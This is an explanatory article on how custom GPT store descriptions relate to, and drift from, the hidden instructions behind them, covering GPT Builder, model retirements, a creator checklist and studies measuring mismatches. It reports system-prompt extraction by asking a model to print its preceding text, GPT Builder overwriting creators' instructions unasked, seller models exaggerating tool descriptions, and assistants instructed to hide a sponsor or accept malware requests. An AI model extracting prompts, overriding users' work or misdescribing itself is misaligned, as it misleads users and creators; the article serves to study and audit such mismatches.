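# Custom GPT store descriptions and what the assistants actually do

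## What a custom GPT is and what its store listing shows

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose. Its creator, a person or organisation, writes instructions for the model to follow in every conversation, and can add files for it to consult and tools for it to use. None of this takes programming. The creator can keep the GPT private, share it by link, or publish it in the GPT Store, a public catalogue that OpenAI runs inside ChatGPT, where people who have never heard of the creator can find it with a keyword search.

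Those people can judge an assistant by its name and a sentence or two of description. For *Expertise Fog on the GPT Store*, Wolfe and Hiniker of the University of Washington searched the store for "legal" on 25 February 2024. The first result was Legal+, whose description began "Your personal AI lawyer". Users had already held more than 10,000 conversations with it. Someone reading that entry learns what the creator chose to call the assistant and roughly how popular it is, but not whether a lawyer helped make it, which country's law it covers, whether it has any legal texts to consult or what instructions it was given. How much a reader can learn from the public text depends on how that text relates to the custom GPT's configuration, which is everything else the creator sets up.

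### The configuration, field by field

Suppose a housing charity wants an assistant that answers tenants' questions. The charity first fills in three fields that OpenAI's help page for creators, *Creating and editing GPTs*, calls "user-facing". The name appears in search results and at the top of the chat. The description is a short summary of what the assistant does and for whom, and people see it in the store before they open the assistant. Conversation starters are sample prompts, such as "Can my landlord keep my deposit?", that appear as buttons before the conversation begins.

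Next, in the instructions, the charity tells the model to ask which country the tenant lives in before answering, use plain language, and never draft a court filing. ChatGPT applies this text to every conversation with the GPT. Wolfe and Hiniker point out that the instructions are the only working part a custom GPT must have.

Knowledge is OpenAI's name for uploaded files that the model can draw on when it answers. A creator can attach up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each. The charity might upload its tenants' handbook. OpenAI advises creators to put rules in the instructions rather than in these files, so the files in a well-made custom GPT supply facts for the model to use as the instructions direct.

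Capabilities are switches for tools: web search, image generation, a canvas for drafting longer documents, and a code interpreter that runs calculations and analyses data. Apps, which are in the same part of the editor, let the assistant work with outside services that the user has connected to ChatGPT. Actions also connect the assistant to outside services, but the creator chooses and defines the connection. With an action, the charity's assistant could send a tenant's postcode to the charity's database and get back the address of the nearest advice office. A custom GPT can't use apps and actions at the same time.

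Last, the creator can recommend a model. Users can switch to another model if their account offers one, and ChatGPT may substitute a similar model when the recommended one is unavailable to them. So two people can use the same custom GPT but talk to different models.

The description and the instructions are separate text boxes, and only the instructions affect the GPT's answers. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says users can read the description or the conversation starters to understand what a custom GPT is for, and then send a message. The reply will depend on the GPT's "configured instructions, knowledge, and enabled capabilities", a list that does not include the description.

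In practice this means that either text can change while the other stays put. If the charity rewrote its instructions tomorrow so that every answer ended by recommending one law firm, the description in the store would still be the old sentence until somebody edited it. The charity could also promote its assistant from "help for tenants" to "your personal housing lawyer" without touching anything the assistant works from. OpenAI describes no link in the editor that would keep the two boxes in step. (The creator may not have written either of them, since GPT Builder, a chat tool inside ChatGPT, can fill in both from a conversation about what the creator wants.)

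### What a stranger sees

Who can read a custom GPT's instructions depends on how its creator shares it. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists three permission levels: "Can chat", "Can view settings" and "Can edit". In a workspace (an organisation's shared ChatGPT account), a creator can give colleagues "Can view settings", which lets them read the configuration, including the instructions. The store and public links support only "Can chat", so people who find the GPT that way cannot read its instructions.

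The stranger instead sees the listing, which is everything a custom GPT displays before the first message. The table combines OpenAI's current account of the public parts with what Wolfe and Hiniker saw in early 2024. OpenAI says a public page "may include" these items, so not every listing will have all of them.

| Part of the custom GPT | What a store user sees |
|---|---|
| Name, icon, category | Shown |
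| Description | Shown |
| Conversation starters | Shown |
| Creator | Name, verified website or social profiles, if the creator supplied them |
| Usage figures | Ratings where available; in early 2024, also a rough count of conversations |
| Capabilities | Tools may appear by name |
| Recommended model | Suggested at the start of a conversation |
| Apps | ChatGPT may prompt the user to connect one |
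| Actions | Set-up hidden, though ChatGPT may ask for approval before sending data |
| Knowledge files | Hidden |
| Instructions | Hidden |

Several of the visible parts, such as the capabilities, are less informative than they seem. Wolfe and Hiniker found that the page for Tech Support Advisor, one of OpenAI's own custom GPTs, mentioned "Browsing" but didn't indicate which sources it browsed or why that would help with tech support. Such a label shows that a tool is switched on, but not what the instructions have the model do with it.

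The creator's name is better evidence, within limits. To publish to everyone, a creator may have to complete a profile, which OpenAI may verify for a personal account through billing details or ownership of a web domain. A verified domain helps users who already know the organisation behind it. Verification establishes who the creator is, or at least who pays the bill, but not whether they know any law. In early 2024, the author field on OpenAI's own custom GPTs read only "ChatGPT", which didn't identify the creator.

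The description is supposed to inform users, but OpenAI notes that the user-facing fields also affect how easily people can find a custom GPT, and some creators have clearly written theirs to show up in searches. The description of Legal Pro, ninth in the "legal" results, ended with the hashtag "#Legal". One assistant for medical students had a description that repeated its own name and then listed search terms: medical terminology, medical school, molecular biology. Creators stood to gain from more users because OpenAI promised, when the store opened, to pay those in the United States according to how much people used their custom GPTs. Creators could also use actions to steer users towards their own products.

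Wolfe and Hiniker ran the same search for "medical" and "financial" and recorded the top ten names and descriptions for each word. Many used the title of a profession. Medical GPT was described as a "friendly virtual doctor", and Financial Analyst's description included "a senior financial analyst with 20 years of experience", which can't be literally true of software released a few months earlier. Others were nearly uninformative. An assistant called "Legal" had a description about generating high-quality text, with no mention of law. Two of the ten medical results, Medical Advice and Medical AI, had the same description, "helpful dialogue simulation roleplay Dr-Brinkhouse". A patient who picked Medical Advice for its name would have had to notice the word "roleplay" and guess what it meant.

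Wolfe and Hiniker call this pattern "Expertise Fog", when an interface directs people to a supposed expert without establishing that it has any expertise. The thirty listings give a vivid picture of what store users faced, though they come from three searches made over one day. The listings don't show that the assistants were bad. Wolfe and Hiniker did not have the assistants' instructions, and they write that they could not judge the advice because they are not lawyers, doctors or financial experts. The typical user also lacks this expertise, and presumably looks for an expert for that reason.

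A listing also doesn't show how much a creator has added to the standard model. In *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) wrote that custom GPTs first struck him as little more than "ChatGPT in a trench coat", a wrapper around the standard model with some prompts written in advance. After more time with them, he began to see "glimpses of something more than that", because the features could produce interesting results in combination. Both impressions can be right, about different custom GPTs. Where a creator has added no data and no action, as Wolfe and Hiniker observe, only a piece of text separates the assistant from ordinary ChatGPT, and anyone who could read that text could reproduce the assistant. By contrast, Consensus, one of the first assistants that OpenAI featured in the store, searched 200 million academic papers. The store shows both kinds as an icon with a name and a line of description,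 and users can't reliably tell from that line which kind they are opening.

### From launch to scheduled retirement

OpenAI announced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023 in *Introducing GPTs*, which promised a store later that month. The store opened on 10 January 2024, at first only to paying subscribers. By then, users had created more than three million custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. Today anyone who signs in to ChatGPT can use a public custom GPT.

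That figure includes every custom GPT people had made, even private experiments, so it overstates the size of the store. For a custom GPT to appear there, its creator had to save it for "Everyone" and verify a profile. Those shared only by link were not listed. Wolfe and Hiniker, writing soon afterwards, put the number on offer in the tens of thousands.

OpenAI began restricting the creation of new custom GPTs in the summer of 2026. People with personal accounts could still publish to the store in July, according to that month's version of OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. By 18 August, a user had quoted a new rule in a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Under that rule, personal accounts, including paid ones, could no longer create or publish custom GPTs. Existing GPTs still worked, and their creators could edit them if their plan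 allowed it.

On 11 September, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it planned to retire custom GPTs altogether and replace them with plugins, which are packages that combine reusable instructions with reference files and connected apps. On 26 October, it ended the creation of new custom GPTs in the affected Enterprise workspaces, except in FedRAMP workspaces, which operate under the US government's security programme for cloud services. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement for 11 December 2026, when custom GPTs stop running.

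Some workspaces have longer, and their deadline has changed. The September notes gave 11 February 2027 for workspaces with an approved deferral, and OpenAI later gave FedRAMP workspaces the same date. By 4 December its help centre listed 28 February 2027 for both groups, according to *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a Comms With AI guide for communications teams that its author checked against OpenAI's pages that day. The later date is the one to use, but OpenAI tells customers to follow the notice for their own account or workspace, which may give a different timetable.

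When a custom GPT will disappear depends on where its creator made it, so users can't reliably tell the date from their own plan. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public custom GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace is part of the Enterprise transition even for someone who opens it from a personal account.

The question of how far to trust a short description will outlast the GPT Store, because other platforms also let strangers use assistants made by ordinary users. Quora's Poe is one such platform, and *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom ChatGPT Apps* (2024) likened its payments to creators to OpenAI's plans. Plugins and skills also have descriptions. Skills are files of instructions that ChatGPT and its competitors now load when a task seems to need them.

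## How the description gets written and goes out of date

The editor for custom GPTs has two tabs, and a description can come from either. In the Configure tab, the creator types it into a form, alongside the instructions and other fields. In the Create tab, the creator tells GPT Builder what the assistant is for, and GPT Builder fills in the same form during the conversation. A reply in *Should you ever edit the Custom GPT instruction directly*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, points out that the form has an edit box for every field, so a creator can fill in everything without GPT Builder and even upload their own picture.

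OpenAI's *Custom GPTs* (2025), a guide for workplaces, advises newcomers to start by chatting in the Create tab, let ChatGPT draft the instructions, and then fine-tune in Configure. By about a week after the launch, Willison had talked to people with a little experience, and most of them thought creators should avoid the Create tab once they had made their first GPT. Someone who follows OpenAI's advice gets a description written by ChatGPT, which stays in the listing unless they notice and replace it.

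### What GPT Builder asks the creator

GPT Builder is ChatGPT running on its own set of instructions, or prompt, which people extracted within days of the launch. On 13 November 2023, Willison opened an empty Create tab and asked the tool to print the text that came before his message, getting all of it in two tries. The same day, Tz-H posted a nearly identical copy on GitHub in *GPTs Builder Instructions* (2023). Models sometimes invent text when people ask for their prompts, so the matching copy is some evidence that the text is real. OpenAI later published the prompt, according to an update note in PromptHub's *What we can learn from OpenAI, Perplexity, TLDraw, and Vercel's system prompts*. DataLearner AI's *OpenAI的GPTs是如何被创建的* (2024), a Chinese article, reproduces the official version, which has the same steps with small changes.

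GPT Builder writes a description as soon as the creator sends a first message giving a broad goal, such as "help tenants who have problems with a landlord". It does this by calling a function named update_behavior, which writes into the form. This first call must include a "context" (the text that becomes the instructions), a description and some sample prompts. Willison's copy also required a welcome message, a field that ChatGPT did not yet display and that OpenAI's published version leaves out.

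GPT Builder next suggests a name and must get the creator to confirm it. It then generates a profile picture without asking, checks whether the creator likes it, and produces new ones until they do. Once the picture is settled, it asks how the assistant should behave, covering five areas one question at a time: role and goal, constraints, guidelines, whether to ask for clarification, and personality. For constraints, the prompt includes a suggested question like "What should be emphasized or avoided?" After each answer, GPT Builder calls update_behavior again.

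Unlike with the name and the picture, the tool "will not prompt for, or confirm values for" the description or the sample prompts during these steps, though it must still generate new ones whenever the context changes. Finally, it invites the creator to try the assistant in a preview pane beside the chat. From then on, it treats every message as a request for a change.

A creator can therefore approve a name, reject four pictures, answer questions about tone, and publish without GPT Builder ever mentioning the store description, though the creator can read it in the Configure tab at any time. OpenAI presumably wanted a short interview, and confirming every field after every answer would be tedious. But the interview skips the sample prompts and the description, the two parts of the listing that do most to tell a stranger what the assistant does.

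### Why the result tends to be generic

Wolf's *OpenAI GPT Builder's Prompt & Instructions* gives a fuller copy of the prompt, including the definition of each field. Wolf got it by pasting in one sentence that asked GPT Builder for the text above in a code box. He works for Pickaxe, a company that sells its own tool for building AI assistants. In this copy, the instructions can run to 8,000 characters and the description to 100, and GPT Builder has to write the description "from the style, tone, and perspective of the GPT".

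The description's timing probably matters more than its length. When GPT Builder writes the first description, it has little to work from except the creator's stated goal. It can't mention that the assistant covers only England, because the creator hasn't decided that yet, or that the assistant gets court deadlines wrong, because nobody has tried it. Later versions can draw on more instructions, but those still describe what the creator wants. The preview comes last, and a bad test result reaches the description only if the creator reports it and the model then revises the public text as well as the instructions.

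This argument from the prompt doesn't show that GPT Builder's descriptions are vaguer than the ones people write unaided. Many creators write vague or inflated text without help. It isn't clear from the thirty listings Wolfe and Hiniker collected who or what wrote them.

A reply in the forum thread *How to create a description for GPT* includes a sample of the data behind a listing, for an assistant that writes descriptions of other assistants. Its own description begins "A specialized assistant for creating optimal descriptions of custom GPT-based chatbots" and goes on to mention unique features and capabilities. At 143 characters, it exceeds the limit in Wolf's copy, so GPT Builder may not have written it. The description is so vague that it's hard to think of a configuration change that would make it false, other than giving the assistant a different job. But someone comparing two such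 assistants can't tell from "specialized" and "optimal" what either one does differently.

According to the same reply, the store's search results cut off descriptions that are too long for the box, so creators should put the important words first. A warning at the end of a long description, such as "England only", may not appear in the search results, where people choose an assistant.

OpenAI foresaw that the fields could become inconsistent. In both Wolf's copy and the published version, whenever GPT Builder updates one field, it must also update any others that no longer match. In particular, a new name requires a matching description and context. This safeguard works only when the creator uses GPT Builder, so an edit typed straight into the form doesn't trigger it. The model also decides what counts as inconsistent, and a description as vague as "your friendly guide to renting" would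 still fit after almost any change to the other fields.

None of this shows how GPT Builder behaves now. OpenAI's help page from 2026 says only that ChatGPT "will help draft the GPT for you", and the workplace guide, updated in May 2026, doesn't explain whether the tool asks about the description. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models several times since it published the prompt, and it may have rewritten the prompt too. The old prompt is still the best evidence for how descriptions were written in the first months, although the number of creators who used GPT Builder is unknown.

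### Add a Walrus

GPT Builder can also change the instructions when the creator has asked for something else. Willison built a custom GPT called Add a Walrus, which takes a photo from the user and returns a picture with a walrus in it. He wrote the instructions by hand in Configure, with some care, then switched to Create and asked GPT Builder for a logo. GPT Builder replaced his instructions with its own without asking him, and he could not get the originals back.

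Willison traced the problem to the line in the prompt that makes every user message a command to "process and update your GPT's behavior". The field definitions suggest that the tool had contradictory instructions. In both Wolf's copy and the version OpenAI published, the function that makes profile pictures comes with a note not to call update_behavior afterwards. Elsewhere, the same prompt requires the tool to call update_behavior after every interaction. If both rules were already there in November, both applied to a request for a logo, and in Willison's case the tool followed the wrong one.

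The replacement text reads more like a store description than a set of orders. It begins by naming the GPT, says it "is designed to interact with users", and gives its main function as using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to "modify user-uploaded photos". Willison thought the text worked fine, but Add a Walrus didn't modify photos. The model described the photo in words, added a walrus to the description, and had DALL-E draw a new picture from it. When Willison uploaded a photo of three people on a conference stage, he got back a picture that looked nothing like it.

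Willison doesn't give the actual store description, but suppose GPT Builder had then written "I add a walrus to your photos." That sentence would match the instructions and still mislead anyone who wanted their own photo back with a walrus in it. If OpenAI later supplied an image model that could edit the uploaded photo directly, the description would become true without anyone changing it.

Willison mentions other occasions when GPT Builder's rewrite dropped details that he had refined over several attempts. GPT Builder also rewrote the instructions for his Animal Chefs, which answers recipe requests with a story told by an invented animal cook. The new instructions give a narwhal and a pangolin as examples of unusual animals, and the assistant picked those two far too often. Willison doesn't say whether the examples were originally his.

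Other creators reported similar losses in *Updating an existing custom GPT will randomly overwrite your instructions*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. One asked GPT Builder for help with conversation starters, saved them, and then found that it had also changed and shortened the instructions. Another spent three hours answering its questions and was left with one sentence, about the last question. The person who started the thread lost both conversation starters and instructions, and reloading the page didn't bring the old text back. When PromptHub tried to extract GPT Builder's prompt, the tool copied that prompt into the instructions of the GPT being built.

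These complaints come from people who had trouble, so they don't show how often it happened. One participant in the thread blamed imprecise requests and found it helped to ask GPT Builder to just talk for a while before building anything. Another always used the words "add" or "expand", which normally worked. OpenAI's editor now keeps a version history, so a creator who notices a loss can restore an earlier version.

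### How an accurate description becomes false

In this invented example, a housing charity opens GPT Builder and types, "Make an assistant that explains tenants' rights using our handbook." GPT Builder produces the description "I help tenants understand their rights, with clear answers from our trusted handbook." The charity uploads the handbook, tries a few questions and publishes. At this point the description is accurate. Over the next year the charity makes three changes.

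1. It tells GPT Builder that the assistant should answer only for England, because the law in Scotland is different. GPT Builder adds the rule to the instructions and leaves the description alone, since nothing in it contradicts the rule. A tenant in Glasgow has no way of knowing about the limit until the assistant turns them away.
2. The handbook goes out of date, and a member of staff deletes the file in Configure. The assistant now answers from whatever the model learned in training. "From our trusted handbook" is false.
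3. Another colleague adds an action that sends the user's postcode to a partner law firm and returns the firm's nearest office. The description has no word about it.

Each change was sensible when someone made it, and nobody at the charity has lied. An accurate replacement would have fitted within GPT Builder's 100-character limit: "England only. General answers about renting; sends your postcode to a partner law firm."

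Only the first change went through GPT Builder, so OpenAI's consistency rule could not catch the other two. Removals like the second are easy to miss because the assistant keeps answering just as fluently from a worse source. The editor's rules can also force a removal. A creator who wants to use apps, for instance, has to give up any actions, which the description may still mention. Restoring an earlier version can cause problems too. OpenAI warns that if the old version has actions, the creator may have to set up the actions' authentication again. Until then, a description that was accurate for the old version may mention a live lookup that doesn't work.

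A creator may correct a description but never publish the correction, because the editor saves changes to a draft and the public version stays the same until the creator presses Update. OpenAI's workplace guide warns that the button is "easy to miss", especially for someone returning to an existing GPT.

A custom GPT can change without any action from its creator, because when OpenAI retires a model, it moves the custom GPTs that used it to a similar one. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-4o and several other models left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and that three versions of GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March. OpenAI moved custom GPTs on retired models to the closest equivalent among GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o within custom GPTs until 3 April, so for seven weeks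 the same assistant could run on GPT-4o for them and on a newer model for other users.

Listings that name their model go out of date most obviously when the model is replaced. In 2023 Willison made a GPT called Just GPT-4, which switched off web browsing, image generation and the code interpreter so that he could use the model alone. Any copy still running under that name is now using a much newer model. The effect on other descriptions is harder to predict. A newer model may follow the same instructions better, which would make a description of careful, step-by-step answers more accurate. It may also be chattier or refuse different things. One creator in the thread about overwritten instructions complained that the same prompt gave different results from release to release. OpenAI judges the "closest equivalent" for models in general, and its notice doesn't mention any check against each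 GPT's description.

A creator who spots the problem may be unable to fix it. According to OpenAI, editing requires an eligible subscription, so someone who moves to a cheaper plan can lose the ability to change a GPT that the public can still use. A GPT also becomes read-only once its creator migrates it to a plugin. In both cases, the old description stays until the GPT is retired.

Moving to plugins can also make a description wrong. Pickaxe, which wants to attract creators leaving custom GPTs, reports that OpenAI's planned migration turns a GPT's instructions into a skill inside a plugin and keeps its connected apps, but that creators must rebuild custom actions separately. If the charity reused its old description without rebuilding its lookup of advice offices, any mention of that lookup would be wrong from the plugin's launch.

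### Descriptions that outside directories generate

People also find custom GPTs through websites unconnected to OpenAI, and some of these sites publish their own descriptions. One directory's page for *GPT-Builders' Assistant*, a custom GPT that helps people configure other custom GPTs, has two descriptions. The creator's is 16 words long and begins "Effortless GPT Creation". Below it is a description of about 60 words, labeled "Generated by ChatGPT".

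The longer text adds almost nothing to the creator's line. It describes the assistant as "a comprehensive tool" suited to beginners, experienced users, developers, content creators and curious enthusiasts, groups that don't appear in the creator's line. The page doesn't give ChatGPT's source, but it was probably the listing, since outsiders normally can't read a public GPT's instructions. If GPT Builder wrote the creator's line, then ChatGPT produced both the summary of what the creator asked for and the expansion that the directory published.

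The same page carries a notice that the GPT "has been removed or is inactive", but further down it still has instructions to press a button and open the assistant. A description can therefore stay online after the assistant is gone, and a creator who corrects the official listing may leave other versions unchanged elsewhere. One page can't show how common this is, and this directory does at least label its generated text.

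### A checking procedure for creators

Creators who are moving a custom GPT to a plugin can use the move to check whether the description still matches what the assistant does. Anyone who can still edit a GPT can check the GPT itself in the same way.

1. Copy the description, the conversation starters and the full instructions into a text file before opening the Create tab. Several people in the forum threads adopted this habit after losing their work. *Lost / Unsaved Update with GPT Builder* recommends pressing Update after every exchange with GPT Builder, so that the version history has a copy of each step. For a GPT that is already public, that would also put each unchecked step in front of users, so the text file is safer.
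2. After any session with GPT Builder, open Configure and compare every field with the saved copy, including the ones the conversation never touched.
3. Go through the description phrase by phrase and find the part of the configuration that makes each phrase true. "From our handbook" needs a file, and "finds your nearest office" needs a working action. Cut any phrase with nothing behind it.
4. Then read the configuration and look for things a stranger would want to know before typing anything: which country the assistant covers, whose products it recommends, where it sends data. Put the most important of these at the start of the description, where the search page won't cut it off.
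5. Test the assistant in the preview. OpenAI suggests writing 10 to 15 questions with their correct answers. Make sure that at least one question tests each phrase in the description and that one falls just outside what the assistant covers, and write down which model answered.
6. Press Update, then open the public page from an account that doesn't own the GPT and read what is there. Search for the name on the web as well, and ask any directory with a wrong description to correct it.
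7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 whenever someone edits the instructions, removes a file, changes an action or restores an old version, and whenever OpenAI announces that it is retiring a model. The creator has to watch for those announcements, because the form will look exactly as it did before.

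## Comparing a description with the instructions behind it

Few people see both a custom GPT's description and its instructions. The creator does, as does any colleague with "Can view settings" access, and researchers have seen thousands more sets of instructions by prompting public GPTs to print them. Anyone with both texts can look for a description-instructions mismatch, where the description says something materially different from the instructions. This takes no special software, but it does take a method, because a description may have a dozen words and the instructions a thousand. Almost any description therefore omits most of what is in the instructions.

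An invented housing assistant has this description: "Your personal housing lawyer. Expert, up-to-date help for tenants across the UK. Drafts letters and court forms." Its instructions follow.

> You are a solicitor with 20 years' experience of housing law. Answer from the attached 2023 tenants' guide. Cover England only. Write letters to landlords on request, but never draft court forms. Keep answers under 200 words. If the tenant needs a lawyer, recommend Larkfield Law and no other firm. Do not mention that Larkfield Law made this assistant.

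### Checking in both directions

The checklist for creators already involves checking the description against the configuration and the configuration against the description. Anyone comparing the two texts can do the same, but should first split the description into separate claims, each of which could be false while the others are true. Three of the full description's six claims are in the phrase "Expert, up-to-date help for tenants across the UK": the help is expert, it is current, and it covers the whole country.

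Splitting the comparison into small questions takes longer than reading both texts and forming an impression, but it gives more consistent answers. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of AI agents that write descriptions for the tools they sell, used a model to mark which of twelve named data fields each description mentioned, ignoring vague phrases, and then compared those fields with the tool's recorded output. A second model repeated the marking on a sample and agreed with the first on 97% of decisions in one market and 99% in another. The method also found exaggeration in the final descriptions by one seller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which averaged 4.7 unsupported claims in the first market and 3.3 in the second. No other seller model averaged more than 0.8.

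The next step is to search the instructions for each claim and copy out the line that settles it. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of skills, allows four results for such a pair: the claim is supported, contradicted, unknown because the evidence is incomplete, or not applicable because the statement commits the skill to nothing. The last two are also useful to people working by hand, who then don't have to call every pair a match or a mismatch.

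A claim in a custom GPT's description may be true even if nothing in the instructions matches it. The underlying model can already write a letter to a landlord, so "drafts letters" would probably be true without any mention of letters in the instructions. If neither the instructions nor the rest of the configuration settles a claim, someone would have to test the assistant to find out whether it is true.

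In the second pass, the reader goes through the instructions line by line and checks whether the description gives any hint of each one. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, express the two passes as a comparison of sets. If D is everything a skill declares and A is everything it contains, the first pass finds what is in D but not in A, and the second finds what is in A but not in D. Someone who made only the first pass over the housing assistant would never learn about Larkfield Law, because the description contains nothing about recommendations.

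| Line | What the other text has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Description: "personal housing lawyer" | "You are a solicitor" | The texts agree, but it is false: false identity |
| Description: "expert" | Nothing that could settle it | Too generic |
| Description: "up-to-date" | A guide from 2023 | Outdated |
| Description: "across the UK" | England only | Overstated ability |
| Description: "drafts letters" | Letters on request | Supported |
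| Description: "drafts court forms" | Never draft court forms | Overstated ability |
| Instructions: under 200 words | Nothing | Harmless omission |
| Instructions: recommend only Larkfield Law | Nothing | Missing information |
| Instructions: don't mention who made it | Nothing | Deliberately concealing |

### Six kinds of mismatch

A description is too generic when hardly any configuration would make it false, as with the word "expert". Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, complained that many descriptions in the store were too general to show what a custom GPT did or when to use it. They added that in extreme cases a description might exaggerate or not match the GPT's function, but they didn't measure how often this happened.

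The 2025 conference version of *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* found that, in a collection of 722,349 custom GPTs, about 76% of the descriptions contained at least two of the words "expert", "guide", "help", "assist" and "create". This shows how much vocabulary the descriptions share, but a description can contain two of these words and still be specific, as in "Helps ward managers create night-shift rotas".

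A description has missing information when it is accurate but leaves out something that matters, such as a country limit or a commercial tie. It overstates ability when it claims something that the configuration rules out or doesn't supply. The housing assistant's description overstates ability twice. The claim about court forms is the worse of the two, because a tenant who chose the assistant to prepare for a hearing would find out that the claim was false only after explaining the whole case.

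A comparison of the two texts is most likely to miss false claims of identity or credentials. Creators often open their instructions with "You are a..." to set the tone and vocabulary of the answers. In a store listing, a stranger would take the same words to mean that a qualified person is behind the assistant. Since both texts contain the claim, a careless checker will mark it as a match, and a language model may score the pair higher for consistency. The checker has to use outside knowledge, such as the fact that software can't be a solicitor. If the description said that a solicitor had reviewed the answers, the checker would need to find out who that was.

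An outdated description was once true. For example, "up-to-date" may have been a fair description of the housing assistant in 2023. It can be hard to tell an outdated claim from one that was always inflated from the texts alone, but the version history will usually show which it is.

Showing deliberate concealment requires evidence that someone meant to keep a particular fact from users. The last line of the housing assistant's instructions is very clear evidence of that intent.

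### Mistakes, deceit and omissions that matter

Most mismatches between a description and its instructions have a mundane explanation. The housing charity in the earlier example deleted a handbook and forgot that the description mentioned it. A reviewer should therefore call a description deceptive only after finding an instruction that hides a specific fact, and someone who gains from hiding it. "Do not mention that Larkfield Law made this assistant" is such an instruction, because it hides a conflict of interest from a tenant. A general order such as "Never reveal these instructions" doesn't count, because it protects the creator's work. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, point out that many creators are reluctant to disclose their instructions because others could use them to clone the assistant.

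The nearest thing to a count of mistakes and deceit comes from skills. Wu and colleagues found differences between declared and actual capabilities in most of the 49,943 skills they scanned, and classified the likely cause of 163,754 of these differences. They attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Fixed rules produced a little under half of the labels and a language model produced the rest, and nobody checked the intent labels by hand. The oversight share also includes about 8,000 cases that the classifier called ambiguous. What a developer left out still seems to be a better clue to intent than the omission itself. The classifier called 10% of the differences involving files adversarial, compared with 56% of those involving passwords and other credentials, and 96% of those involving text written to take control of the assistant.

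Intent doesn't determine how much an omission matters. The charity that forgot to mention an action sending tenants' postcodes to a law firm didn't mean to deceive anyone, but a tenant who knew about it might have gone elsewhere. A creator might also lie about something that no user cares about. A workable test is to add the omitted fact to the description and ask whether some of the people it was written for would now choose a different assistant. Adding "Answers are under 200 words" would put off hardly anyone, while "Recommends only the firm that made it" would put off many tenants.

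That test still relies on the texts. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) argues that reading a skill's files can show that two statements conflict, but not whether the conflict will affect what the assistant does. Perhaps the housing assistant drafts court forms anyway when a tenant insists. In that case the description is accurate about its behaviour, the instructions are misleading, and the creator's problem is that the assistant doesn't follow them.

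### The 2024 measurement

In July 2024, Hou and colleagues published the main attempt to measure these mismatches across whole stores. They gathered custom assistants from six platforms and obtained both a description and instructions for 42,892 of them: 24,796 from FlowGPT, 12,234 from the GPT Store and 5,862 from Poe. FlowGPT and Poe let creators publish their instructions, but the GPT Store doesn't, so the researchers extracted those instructions from the custom GPTs.

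The researchers gave each description and its instructions to Llama3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and prompted it to assess how relevant the two texts were to each other, whether their details matched and whether their tasks were compatible. The model returned a reason and a score from 0, for completely different tasks, to 1, for instructions that precisely extended the description. The software made up to three attempts to get a usable output. The researchers counted any score below 0.6 as an inconsistency, and 35.31% of the pairs scored below that threshold.

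That comes to about 15,146 assistants, the number the paper's abstract gives for those with "misleading descriptions". That wording is stronger than the method supports, because the researchers used Llama3-8B to judge whether two texts were consistent and didn't ask users whether they had been misled.

The researchers grouped the model's reasons and singled out two, mismatched details (2,098 assistants) and missing information (1,440). Other groups covered general descriptions paired with specific instructions, texts with a different focus or no logical connection, and pairs in which one text described a real task and the other a fictional one. The two counts are probably not totals, because a chart of reasons by score in a later version of *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* shows about 6,600 instances of mismatched details alone. The chart's two largest cells for mismatched details,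 2,148 and 1,450, are close to the two counts.

Two alarming examples fit the category of deliberate concealment. One assistant on FlowGPT had a friendly, half-finished sentence for a description, while its instructions were to accept dangerous requests, including requests for malicious software. Another had a description about its security, but its instructions contained code for spreading viruses.

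At the other extreme, the later version describes "Book Summary", which was supposed to summarise books and answer questions about them. Its entire instructions were the word "hello". Hou and colleagues attribute such cases to oversight, inexperience or experimentation. The scorer correctly marked the description and instructions as a mismatch, but a user who asked Book Summary about a well-known novel would probably have got a summary, because the underlying model can write one without instructions.

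Malicious intent is one of the rarest reasons in the later chart, accounting for about 20 of some 16,000 instances. The researchers warn that the scorer was looking for inconsistency and could have missed malice. In the 2024 study, a separate scan for harmful content flagged 57.38% of the inconsistent assistants. That percentage is a poor guide to the GPT Store, because the study found malicious intent in 54.28% of the instructions it examined from FlowGPT but only 3.19% of those from the GPT Store. The study's list of frequent "toxic" words also includes "love", "power" and "fight", though an assistant was included in the final count only if it had more than one such word and a model also flagged it.

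### What the 35% depends on

The headline figure pools pairs from three stores, and more than half came from FlowGPT. The rates were 33.59% for FlowGPT, 52.85% for Poe and 30.40% for the GPT Store. The GPT Store rate, about 3,700 of the 12,234 pairs compared, is therefore a better starting point for custom GPTs.

Those 12,234 were under 2% of the 663,119 custom GPTs the researchers had collected, and they weren't a random sample, because they included only GPTs whose instructions the researchers had managed to extract. Creators who write careful defences against extraction may also write more careful descriptions, in which case the sample would overstate how common mismatches are. Or they may have more to hide, in which case it would understate it. Models can also invent instructions when asked for them, which would create a false mismatch. The later version reports that the researchers checked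 whether the answers were consistent and filtered out common refusals.

The 2024 version gives no reason for choosing a cut-off of 0.6, but the chart in the later version shows how much the choice matters. The chart counts reasons, and some assistants must have had more than one, so the shares are only approximate for assistants. About 88% of the instances had scores below 0.5, and 72% had scores below 0.3. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would therefore reduce the later version's overall rate from 34.6% to roughly 25%. Lowering it to 0.2 would leave only about 5%, because more than half of all instances have scores of exactly 0.2 or 0.25. The result is fairly stable if a score of 0.25 indicates a real mismatch, which depends on whether Llama3-8B used 0.25 to mean what a person would.

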